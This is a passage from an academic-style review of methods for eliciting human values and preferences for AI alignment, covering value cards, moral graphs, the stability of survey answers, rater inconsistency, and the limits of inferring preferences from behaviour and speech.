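The researchers tested the idea in a simulation. A language model learned to predict which values each reason expressed, starting with labelled reasons from 10% of the available participants. At each step, the strategy picked the 39 people with the largest conflicts, and the researchers supplied the labels the annotators had already given to those people's reasons. They compared this with picking 39 people at random and with picking the individual reasons the model was least certain about.

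The three strategies improved the model at about the same rate. All came close to the best achievable performance once the model had learned from about 30% of the reasons. Choosing people by the size of their conflict had no clear advantage, even for estimating value rankings, the task it was designed for.

One likely cause is that the strategy picked people who had written very little. Someone who mentions one value leaves the other four tied, and a ranking full of ties is usually far from the ranking based on points. These people look inconsistent only because they wrote little, and they provide few reasons for the model to learn from. The simulation also covered only misreadings by the software. Participants could not reply that the software had read their comments correctly and that they now wanted to move their points. It is therefore still unknown whether this kind of questioning helps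 people whose reasons really do conflict with their points.

### From an interview to a value card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) avoid some of this guesswork by interviewing people. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend in may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake. Such values can be much narrower than fairness, since some apply only in a particular context, such as giving advice to someone in distress.

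Participants in their study chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. In the second, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what a good reply should take into account.

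Many participants begin with a rule or a slogan, such as "abortion is murder". The interviewer then asks what good thing the rule protects, or asks about a time when the participant acted on it. If no story comes to mind, it asks about someone the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to. GPT-4 uses the answers to write a value card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to look for when choosing. The participant can edit the card until satisfied. In the study, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

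The list makes a card more precise than a single word. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be labeled "honesty". One is about admitting the limits of the evidence, another about phrasing things so the listener won't misunderstand, and the third about whether the words feel true to the speaker. The woman's remark that a wealth tax is fair could also produce different cards. One might be about whether the people who have gained most contribute most, and another about whether everyone pays the same share. The first would probably count in favor of the tax, but the second might not.

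### The moral graph

The next step is to find out how the cards relate. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who used to follow one card in some context and now follow another. In one, a parent who relied on instilling discipline comes to think it is better to spark a child's curiosity. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. By "wiser", Klingefjord and colleagues mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.

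If most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second and label it with the context. They call the cards and arrows together a moral graph. They rank the cards within each context using PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages. A card scores highly if people judge it wiser than other cards, and more highly still if those cards also have high scores.

Suppose people judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A. In a simple version of the algorithm, every card starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its score along its arrows to the cards judged wiser. B scores 1, A scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57. A and D have each won one comparison, but D ranks higher because it beat a card that had beaten another. The algorithm can rank D above B without anyone having compared them, but this assumes that anyone who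 accepted both judgements would also think D wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for the assumption over one such step, but think it needs more research.

They tested the process on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. They were also shown where their card had ended up, alongside one that others thought wiser and one thought less wise, and 89% considered its position fair. Participants who had opened with an ideological statement were just as likely as others to feel that their values expressed what they cared about.

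The study also provides some evidence that the ranking can identify values that come from experience. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The card these participants most often produced, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. It rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgements came in, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one card on one question, and having considered an abortion is only a rough proxy for expertise.

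### What the participants agreed on

The level of agreement is remarkable for such divisive subjects. The Meaning Alignment Institute ran the study with a grant from OpenAI. Its earlier report on the study, *OpenAI x DFT*, counts 71 possible arrows with enough votes to assess. Disagreement about which card was wiser eliminated only two of them.

This is partly because the study asked a question on which people could agree. The institute reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values a chatbot should use in its reply "despite having different views about abortion itself". Someone who wants abortion banned and someone who wants it legal can both think that a frightened girl should have a wise person to talk to. Such agreement helps a company decide how its chatbot should reply, but it would be less useful to a legislature. A moral graph about the wealth tax might show broad agreement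 that citizens should understand the consequences before they vote, without settling whether to introduce the tax.

GPT-4 may also have influenced the judgements. Its instructions were to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a well-told story may persuade people to accept a change they would otherwise reject. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using participants' own stories in future. A good test would be to write an equally persuasive story for the reverse of each change. If participants accepted those stories as well, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than participants' views about which values are wiser.

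Participants judged cards written for their own question to be wise 38.2% of the time, and cards written for a different question to be wise for their own 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise. It could also mean that many cards are so general that they suit abortion, homework and riots equally well, which would count against the claim that cards give more specific guidance than ordinary principles.

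The participants judged only the process and the moral graph. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on a moral graph, though they were working on one with a new, larger graph. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. The team has since worked with critics of preference-based alignment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value" for aligning institutions as well as AI systems. Its co-authors include Bakker and Tessler, who helped to build the Habermas Machine. Other researchers have extracted values from ordinary chats, or used the Deep Value Benchmark to test whether language models learn people's values or only the surface features of their choices.

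### Reasons that people make up afterwards

All of these methods are less reliable if people choose first and find their reasons later. Liscio and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that moral choices come from intuition, not reasoning. The Dutch consultation was open to this problem because participants divided their points first and explained their choices afterwards. The woman in the wealth-tax discussion may dislike very rich people and call the tax fair because that sounds better.

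Liscio and colleagues reply that they are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. They treat valuing as a deliberative process because they want to support public participation and make its results legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue similarly about AI in general, saying that a reason may justify an action even if it did not cause the action, and that a system could aim to act on the justifications people give.

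This answer is reasonable for some purposes. If the woman defends the tax in public because it is fair, an official can appeal to fairness when explaining the policy to her, and she would find it awkward to object. But the answer gives up much of the view's appeal, which was the hope that values would predict how people respond to new options. If she actually supports the tax because she dislikes the rich, a model that has learned "fairness" from her stated reasons may be wrong about her next vote. Such a model is more useful to an official who has to justify a decision than to someone who wants software to vote for them.

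The interviews behind value cards offer some protection against invented reasons, because they ask about choices people have actually made. It is harder to invent a detailed account of what one paid attention to than to repeat a slogan. But people can also tidy up their memories, and their approval of a card doesn't show that the card is accurate, just as the agents' approval didn't in Fell's study. Stronger evidence would be that the values people name predict their later choices on a different subject better than their earlier choices do. Neither the Dutch study nor the moral graph study tested this.

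### Readers who see different values

Even a sincere reason is of little use to a model if nobody can tell which value it expresses. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, had five computer science students label 50 of the reasons from the Dutch consultation, using 20 categories based on Schwartz's theory. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.0144, so they agreed barely more often than by chance. The same students reached 0.51 when labelling each reason's topic, which suggests that carelessness was not the main problem.

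The study was very small, its instructions encouraged the students to follow their own perspectives, and its categories were not designed for energy policy. Liscio and colleagues' annotators probably had an easier task, because they drew their list of values from the reasons themselves and then settled it together. But disagreement about values in text seems to be normal, since the two evaluators in that study still disagreed on more than half of their shared comparisons, and Singh's two coders also marked mostly different items.

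Dobrinoiu and colleagues respond by trying to predict each reader's labels separately. They gave a small language model examples of how a student had labelled the sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics of similar reasons. With ten examples, its average F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.35. (F1 is 1 if the model finds all of a reader's labels and adds no wrong ones.) This clear improvement from a low base shows that some of the disagreement is systematic. But the method predicts what a reader will see in a text, while the model is supposed to represent the person who wrote it.

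Asking the writer is a better solution, and value cards do this by letting participants correct the description of their own values. This takes each person a quarter of an hour. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because other participants still have to interpret the cards when they judge which is wiser. The moral graph then adds up their judgements as if everyone had understood the cards in the same way. Researchers could check this by giving several people the same card and asking how a chatbot that followed it should answer a new question. If their answers varied as much as the students' labels did, the arrows in the graph would represent much less agreement about how to behave than they appear to.

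## Whether people have stable preferences to be found

Each of the four views assumes that something about a person stays the same, but they differ on what. A model that learns preferences from what people write works only if those preferences last until someone uses its predictions, which may be a year later if a city council consults it. A model of people's values can stay accurate when their votes change, as long as their values last. If people form preferences while they talk, as some researchers think, only the view they reach by reflection has to last.

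A digital representative works only if a person's behaviour in the decision process is stable, but that person can be consistently undecided. Jarrett and colleagues compare expected payoffs, so a model that votes for the tax half the time could represent someone who would do the same.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, analysed interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If everyone with a real opinion had kept it and everyone else had picked a side at random each time, only 30% had a real opinion, since 30% plus half of the remaining 70% makes 65%.

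If answers had varied because people changed their minds over the two years, their answers in the second interview should have predicted those in the third better than their answers in the first did, because less time had passed. Converse found that the two predicted them about equally well. He concluded that the public contained a core of people whose opinions never changed, and others who answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

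Answers from people with no opinion are called non-attitudes. People may give them to oblige an interviewer or to avoid looking ignorant.

The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that nearly everyone has a stable attitude and that the questions are too vague to measure it reliably. The comparison of the three interviews can't refute him, because if people hold fixed views but sometimes misunderstand the question, their first and second answers will also predict the third equally well. Converse also pointed out that people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it. So the questions were clear enough for people who cared, though those people may also be better at making sense of a vague question.

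### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, thought both explanations were incomplete. They describe a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about guaranteed incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He kept changing his answer because he had opinions on both sides, not because he lacked an opinion or because the question was vague.

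To see how common this was, Zaller and Feldman used a telephone survey of 457 Americans about living standards, aid to black Americans and government services. A month later, 360 of them took part again. Before each answer, interviewers asked half of the respondents what the question brought to mind. They asked the other half just after each answer what had been on their minds. On a typical issue, about 40% made remarks on both sides within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two interviews. Some of this conflict may come from the coding, since two coders who read the same case disagreed 10% to 15% of the time. Still, very few people had nothing to say, which is evidence against the idea that most of them had no opinion.

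*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) turned this into a general account. Zaller and Feldman assume that most people are conflicted about most political issues and answer survey questions from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment.

Suppose the woman in the wealth-tax discussion has three considerations in favour of the tax and two against. If one comes to mind at random and she answers from it, she will support the tax 60% of the time, and two of her answers will match 52% of the time. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, she will support it 70% of the time, and two answers will match 58% of the time. If she recalls all five, she will support it every time. Her answers become more stable as she recalls more considerations, even though the considerations themselves stay the same.

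This suggests that a good discussion could stabilise people's answers by bringing out more of their considerations. Answers in the 1987 survey were more stable than usual, which Zaller and Feldman thought was probably due to the short interval and the open questions. But they tentatively found that a single dominant consideration explained people's answers better than a tally of several. If that is right, bringing out more considerations may not help much, because the answer will still depend on which one dominates that day.

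### What two sittings cannot show

The usual measure of stability is retest agreement, the share of questions that people answer the same way when asked again. It was 79.5% for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. Suppose it is 80% for a set of yes/no questions on which opinion is evenly divided.

One possibility is that everyone has a fixed view and misreports it with probability e each time. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

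(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

which gives e ≈ 0.11. Another possibility is that 60% have a fixed view and always report it, while 40% toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers match by luck, so agreement is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The same figure therefore fits a population in which everyone has a view and one in which two-fifths have none.

A third sitting doesn't help. Three yes/no answers either all match or split two to one, so the share of people whose answers all match follows from the agreement between pairs. The difference appears only with four or more sittings:

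| | Everyone misreports 11% of the time | 40% toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two sittings: same answer | 80% | 80% |
| Three sittings: all the same | 70% | 70% |
| Four sittings: split two and two | 6% | 15% |
| Ten sittings: all the same | 30% | 60% |

The difference matters to anyone who builds a model from such answers. If people misreport fixed views, a model that represented those views correctly would match 89% of their answers, and researchers could find the views by repeating the question enough times. If 40% of people instead pick one of two answers at random, no model could match more than 80% of all answers on average, and asking those people again would only produce more random answers.

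### The same choice over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions often enough to tell these cases apart. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, online participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session. In the larger of two studies, these six appeared twice per session, so a participant could judge the same pair of patients up to 20 times. The researchers changed the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

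Three of the repeated comparisons were easy, and over 99% of answers to each favoured the same patient. The other three divided people. In one of them, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work.

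On the easy comparisons, participants chose their own usual patient at least 99% of the time. On the divisive ones, they departed from their usual choice in 12% to 14% of answers. Boerstler and colleagues put the range across both studies at about 10% to 18%. These figures are lower than the corresponding rates of retest disagreement. Someone who chooses the same patient in eight sittings out of ten departs from the usual choice 20% of the time, but two of those ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. Allowing for how much participants varied, the results on the divisive comparisons correspond to a retest agreement of about 80%.

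The results fit neither column of the table and look more like a range of weak and strong preferences than a division between people who have a view and people who don't. On each divisive comparison, between 15 and 23 of just over 50 people never changed their answer. Only a handful should have been so consistent if everyone had misreported a fixed view at the same rate. Only eight or nine people chose their usual patient less than 70% of the time, roughly half the number expected if 40% had been choosing at random. The largest group leaned clearly towards one patient and sometimes chose the other.

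Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations for the changes. Haste was not the cause, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (in one comparison, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). Accidental choices are also unlikely to be the cause, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much either, because the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five features, as they did in the divisive ones.

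The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was for that person. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry method to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weighted features to get a score for each patient. On the divisive comparisons, people were more stable when the two scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this correlation may come from the method itself, because the repeated comparisons were among the choices used to estimate the weights, so someone who wavered on a pair would tend to get similar scores for it. But the slower responses also suggest that people changed their answers when they found the choice hard.

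The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Predictions matched on about 80% of pairs for two sessions with the same person, and on 73% for two different people. The small gap is misleading, because each single-session model was trained on at most 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of a person's sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed one rule perfectly, the predictions of single-session models still matched on only 89% of pairs. Too little data could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

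Only 52 of the 82 people recruited answered enough questions to be included, and none of them had anything at stake. Doctors or patients might have more stable preferences, or might find the choices even harder.

### When the system chooses its questions from unstable answers

Close choices are also the most informative to ask about. If someone would obviously give the kidney to a patient who gains 20 years rather than one who gains five, a model learns little from her answer. Many systems therefore use active learning, in which each new question depends on the answers so far. The reflective dialogue system IRDA does this by asking about the cases it is least certain how to judge. But people's answers may also be least stable on the choices that are hardest for a model to predict.

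*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with simulated people. Each scored options by a weighted sum of features and changed the weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some went from using every feature to using one, others did the reverse, and others switched to entirely new weights. The paper compared two active learning methods with asking random questions.

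Before the change, both methods were more accurate than asking random questions. With five features, the better of the two usually recovered within about 20 questions. With ten features and a complete change of weights, neither did better than random questions, and they sometimes did worse. They had chosen their questions to learn about preferences that no longer existed, and they kept using the old answers.

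The kind of instability also mattered. The better method still beat random questions when people had fixed weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer to a close question. It mostly lost its advantage when their weights varied from one question to the next. A researcher therefore needs to know why answers vary before deciding how to choose the questions. Keswani and colleagues used only simulations, so their results show what could go wrong but not how often it does. A dialogue system could sensibly repeat some early questions near the end, and give less weight to the early answers if the new ones differ.

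### A missing preference or a hard question

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers who train language models on human ratings should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference, and contains no information about what that person values.
- A constructed preference, the kind the third view describes, contains some information but may not carry over to other settings.
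- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a rater who misunderstood the task.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, although it may not be fully settled.

To test whether a person's preferences are consistent, researchers can ask the same question at different times, change its wording, reverse the order of the options, or compare the person's answers to different questions about the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of these tests would reveal that two people understand "helpful" differently, because each person could apply their own meaning consistently.

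The researchers first examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated replies from language models. Among 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair rated by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 pairs, or 20%. But only 65 of those 136 pairs contained identical replies, and a person can reasonably score different replies differently. The researchers therefore narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

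The researchers classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. They counted a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference that someone might have about the content, as with a greeting, and as a constructed preference when they could see good arguments for both scores. One case they called a constructed preference was a neutral reply to a question about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored at 87 and 54. The method is circular, because the researchers inferred whether a preference existed from the content and not from anything the rater said.

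The second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. Differences this large occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24% for two requests about overriding a reactor's safety systems. One of the reactor requests mentioned ignoring alarms, and it was rated 15 points higher on average. Raters may have been responding to the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues say, or may have thought the two requests were not quite equivalent.

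Their most striking result is that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency behind this result did not use repeated answers, however. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it was

(variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings)

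Someone who rates a mild question about privacy at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 gets a high score on this measure, even if they would give the same ratings next month. Raters with low scores also judged prompts to be more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing raters with high scores therefore leaves a stricter group, which would change some verdicts even if everyone's preferences were stable. In the simulation behind the finding, which used five raters per verdict, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and they leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

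The result does show that whom researchers exclude can change what a system learns. This matters for the first view's agreement model, whose main test also left out inconsistent raters. Excluding them made the data cleaner if they had no preference, but if they were torn, or more lenient than the rest, it removed a real part of public opinion.

Inconsistency alone can't show which is true. A person with no view and a person with two equally strong considerations will both seem to choose at random. So will someone who is indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, although for that person choosing either patient at random would be a stable policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one option 75% of the time may have a weak preference that is worth learning from.

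In the kidney studies, the difficulty of the questions better explains the inconsistent answers than non-attitudes do, because the same people were almost perfectly consistent on easy comparisons and slowed down when they wavered. Non-attitudes are more plausible on remote subjects such as who should provide electric power, where Converse found the least stability. The wealth tax probably falls in between, since most people have ideas about fairness and the rich but few have thought about a particular rate. The woman in the discussion is undecided, but her remark shows that she has some relevant views, which a vote would not show.

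### Whether values are more stable

Supporters of the fourth view hope that unstable votes rest on stable values. Keswani and colleagues say that values are generally stable but that people apply them inconsistently. They cite earlier research for this but give no retest figures. The best support in the older data comes from Converse, who found that party loyalty was far more stable than opinions on any policy he examined. Of those opinions, the ones about policies that clearly affected a familiar group were among the most stable. This suggests that broad attachments last longer than particular opinions, but loyalty to a party is not the same as a value.

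Retest evidence is less reassuring for surveys of values themselves. Boerstler and colleagues cite research that found imperfect retest reliability for the moral foundations questionnaire, which asks people how much considerations such as fairness and loyalty matter to their moral judgements.

Even a high figure could mislead, because almost everyone may give the same answer. If each person says "yes, fairness is important" with a probability of 95% every time, retest agreement will be about 90% (0.95² + 0.05²), even though the answers don't distinguish any person from any other. Surveys of values also tend to average several questions, which cancels out some of the error. Suppose ten questions measure the same stable value, each with its own independent error, and the answers to any single question correlate at 0.4 with the same person's answers a month later. The correlation for the average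 of all ten will be

(10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87

The value then looks much more stable than an opinion on one tax, but an average of ten questions about taxing wealth might look just as stable. A fair comparison would use the same number of questions for both.

When values conflict, a decision depends most on how people rank them. The woman can be certain for years that she cares about both fairness and prosperity and still weigh them differently from week to week. Keswani and colleagues report that, in the kidney data, the weights many participants gave to patients' features varied significantly between sessions. These weights are not values, and the models had little data from each session, but the weights are closer to a trade-off between values than a statement that fairness matters is. On present evidence, the general values people endorse may well be more stable than their policy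 preferences, but there is little reason to assume that their priorities among those values are too.

### How to test this with dialogue records

Researchers could settle much of this by asking the same people to discuss and vote on the same question at least four times, several weeks apart. They could vary the wording at random and let people say they have no opinion. Coders who didn't know which conversations came from the same person would then record the reasons people gave in each one.

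The four explanations predict different results. If people have no opinion, their votes and reasons should recur no more often than chance and common talking points would produce. If they draw on mixed considerations, the same few reasons should keep coming back, and each vote should follow whichever reason was most prominent that day. If they misreport a fixed view, their reasons should stay the same and an occasional vote should contradict them. The fourth explanation would gain support if the ranking of values implied by people's reasons stayed the same while their votes changed.

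Testing the third view requires a control group that votes just as often without any discussion, since people may become more consistent merely by remembering their earlier answers. If discussion helps people form lasting preferences, participants' votes should become more stable after the first conversation than the control group's.

Repeating conversations is expensive, but not everyone would have to do it. For ordinary rating tasks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, which in their example adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. A consultation could invite back a random sample of participants and use their results to judge how much to trust everyone else's records.

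## Whether what people say shows what they value

A stable answer may not show what a person values. Someone who calls a wealth tax fair in every interview may value fairness, or may have learned that this is the acceptable thing to say. Asking again can't tell us which explanation is right, because social pressure can last as long as a value does.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation is enough to work out what someone wants. They describe a person by two things. The reward R is a score for how much the person wants each possible action in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible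 situation:

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knew π completely would not know p or R. Suppose the woman in the wealth-tax discussion votes against the tax. She may want to stop it and vote accordingly. Or she may want it to pass, but have a planner that always picks the action worst suited to her aims. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if it were its opposite. The two reversals then cancel out:

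(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A rational person with reward R behaves exactly like an anti-rational person with reward −R, so no experiment could tell them apart. A planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy π would fit the same behavior equally well, whatever the reward.

The usual way to dismiss absurd explanations, such as the anti-rational account of the woman, is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The program for the anti-rational woman is the program for the rational one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as that she wants nothing and follows π mechanically, or that she wants exactly what she is doing at every moment and never makes a mistake. A realistic account is longer because it has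 to specify how large each bias is and when it applies, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the absurd accounts for any programming language that can express such reversals briefly, but they argue only informally that realistic accounts are longer.

An agreement model could still, in principle, predict every rating correctly without showing what anybody values, because the observer in the proof already knows how the person will vote on everything. The problem arises when a system acts on its estimate of someone's reward, or treats some of their choices as mistakes, as a trustee does. Whatever such a system does, some reward fits the evidence and makes the results at least half as bad as the worst possible.

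People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula contains one such assumption, that people's errors are random, and it gives wrong answers when the errors all go in one direction.

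### How far speech helps

The obvious way to find out what someone values is to ask them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that the odds favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but an honest answer from her would settle which is right.

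Speaking is also behaviour, so it is already part of the policy π. If Alice says she wants the money, the anti-rational account is that she doesn't want it and says the opposite of what she wants. This account need not be plausible to show that a statement is evidence of what someone wants only if we assume something about how their words depend on what they want. Alice's own view of which choices were mistakes can't replace that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

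An invented case shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose half of a population supports a wealth tax, supporters voice support 90% of the time, and opponents do so 10% of the time. The probability that someone who voices support really is a supporter is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose that opposing the tax is embarrassing, so opponents voice support half the time. The same remark is then much weaker evidence:

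(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%

Speaking against the tax is still fairly good evidence of opposing it. Only 10% of supporters do so, compared with 50% of opponents, so someone who speaks against the tax has an 83% chance of being an opponent. A model that gives equal weight to remarks on both sides would not account for this difference.

Under pressure, 70% of this evenly divided population voices support for the tax. If people had spoken as freely as in the first case, the same 70% would have meant that 75% supported it. The transcripts alone don't show whether actual support is 50% or 75%, and more transcripts from the same setting wouldn't help. Hearing the same person twice may not help either. A second supportive remark raises the probability that the speaker supports the tax from 64% to 76% if opponents give in at random on each occasion, but leaves it at 64% if the same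 people always give in or hold back.

### Saying what others want to hear

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make a good impression. The economist Timur Kuran describes a related problem, preference falsification, in which people under social pressure publicly claim preferences they don't hold. This is a particular risk in group discussion, where each remark can add to the pressure on the next speaker. If the first three people in a group praise the wealth tax, the fourth may hide her doubts and praise it too, and the transcript will show four supporters. A model that treats these as four independent opinions will be too confident. In a group of business owners, the pressure might instead be to oppose the tax.

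Even private answers can misrepresent what people value. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared the values a language model inferred from people's chats with those people's answers to a questionnaire. One participant had trouble with an item about wanting her country to be secure and stable, and asked, "Do I sound like a Republican if I say I want that?" Another thought that Koreans like herself tend to pick middle answers. A third said that people may answer a survey inaccurately to make themselves feel better, which they could do even if nobody else saw their answers.

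These remarks illustrate kinds of distortion, but not how large they are. To measure the effect of an audience, researchers could randomly assign some participants to state their view to the group and others to write it anonymously. In the invented population above, 70% of those speaking to the group would voice support, compared with about 50% of those writing anonymously if anonymity removed the pressure completely. This would correct the total without identifying which supporters were insincere. An easier check is to compare what people say in a deliberative poll with their own ratings. Someone who praises the tax in the group and then rates it 2 out of 10 may have been polite, or she may have changed her mind.

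### Who speaks, and what goes unsaid

Some people say nothing. Suppose that 28% of a group's members are silent, as was typical in the American deliberative poll, and that 60% of those who speak support a proposal. Total support could then be anywhere from 43% of all members, if every silent member opposed the proposal, to 71%, if they all favoured it, so the transcript doesn't show which side has a majority.

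A member may stay silent because they have no opinion, agree with what someone else has just said, or expect a hostile reaction. Collecting ratings from everyone solves the problem of counting votes, but it doesn't supply the silent members' reasons. If they oppose the tax for a reason that nobody mentioned, a consensus statement drafted from the transcript can't address it.

Unequal speaking time causes a similar error. If one supporter in a group of five speaks ten times and the four opponents speak twice each, most of the remarks (10 of 18) are supportive, though four-fifths of the group is opposed. A time limit on each turn, like the one in the deliberative poll, stops long speeches but not frequent ones. Counting people instead of remarks corrects the total, but a language model given the whole transcript will still receive more of the talkative member's reasoning than of anyone else's.

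Most people also rarely mention the things they take for granted, so a value can be missing from someone's conversations because nothing threatens it. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the language model rated national security as unimportant to one man, at 2 out of 6, because he had never talked about it. He had rated it 5 himself. The researchers call this an error inferred from silence. When the man read the model's explanation, that national security was not something he thought about, he began to doubt his own answer.

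### Telling a representative less than the whole truth

People may also hold back because it pays. In the model of digital representatives by Chen and colleagues, each person tries to minimise

(own preference − group decision)² + cost of explaining

The paper assumes that the cost rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite for a complete explanation. Its finding that nobody reveals everything follows directly from that assumption.

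A numerical version shows how much disclosure can depend on whether the two people agree. Someone who reveals a share α of her preference pays a cost of −ln(1 − α), and her representative gives her preference a weight of α. Take the earlier example of Alice and Bob, in which her support for a wealth tax is 8 out of 10 and the language model's default is 5. She should stop explaining when a little more effort would cost as much as it gained her. This happens when

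1 / (1 − α) = 3 × (8 − group decision)

where 3 is the distance between her preference and the default. If Bob's support is 2, the two representatives pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the decision is 5. The right-hand side is then 9, and both people reveal 8/9 of their preference. If Bob's support is also 8, the decision is 5 + 3α, the right-hand side is 9(1 − α), and both reveal only 2/3. The decision is then 7, although both of them want 8.

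When they disagree, neither can risk keeping quiet, even though the decision would be 5 whether both spoke or both kept quiet. If only Alice kept quiet, the decision would fall to about 3.7.

Alice's preference is the same in both cases, and she says less only because she expects Bob to agree with her. A developer would be wrong to treat the length of her explanation as a sign of how much she cares. People with views close to the default have even less reason to talk. If Bob's support were 6, he would reveal nothing, Alice would reveal 81%, and the decision would be 6.2, which is closer to Bob's preference than the 7 they would have reached by speaking for themselves.

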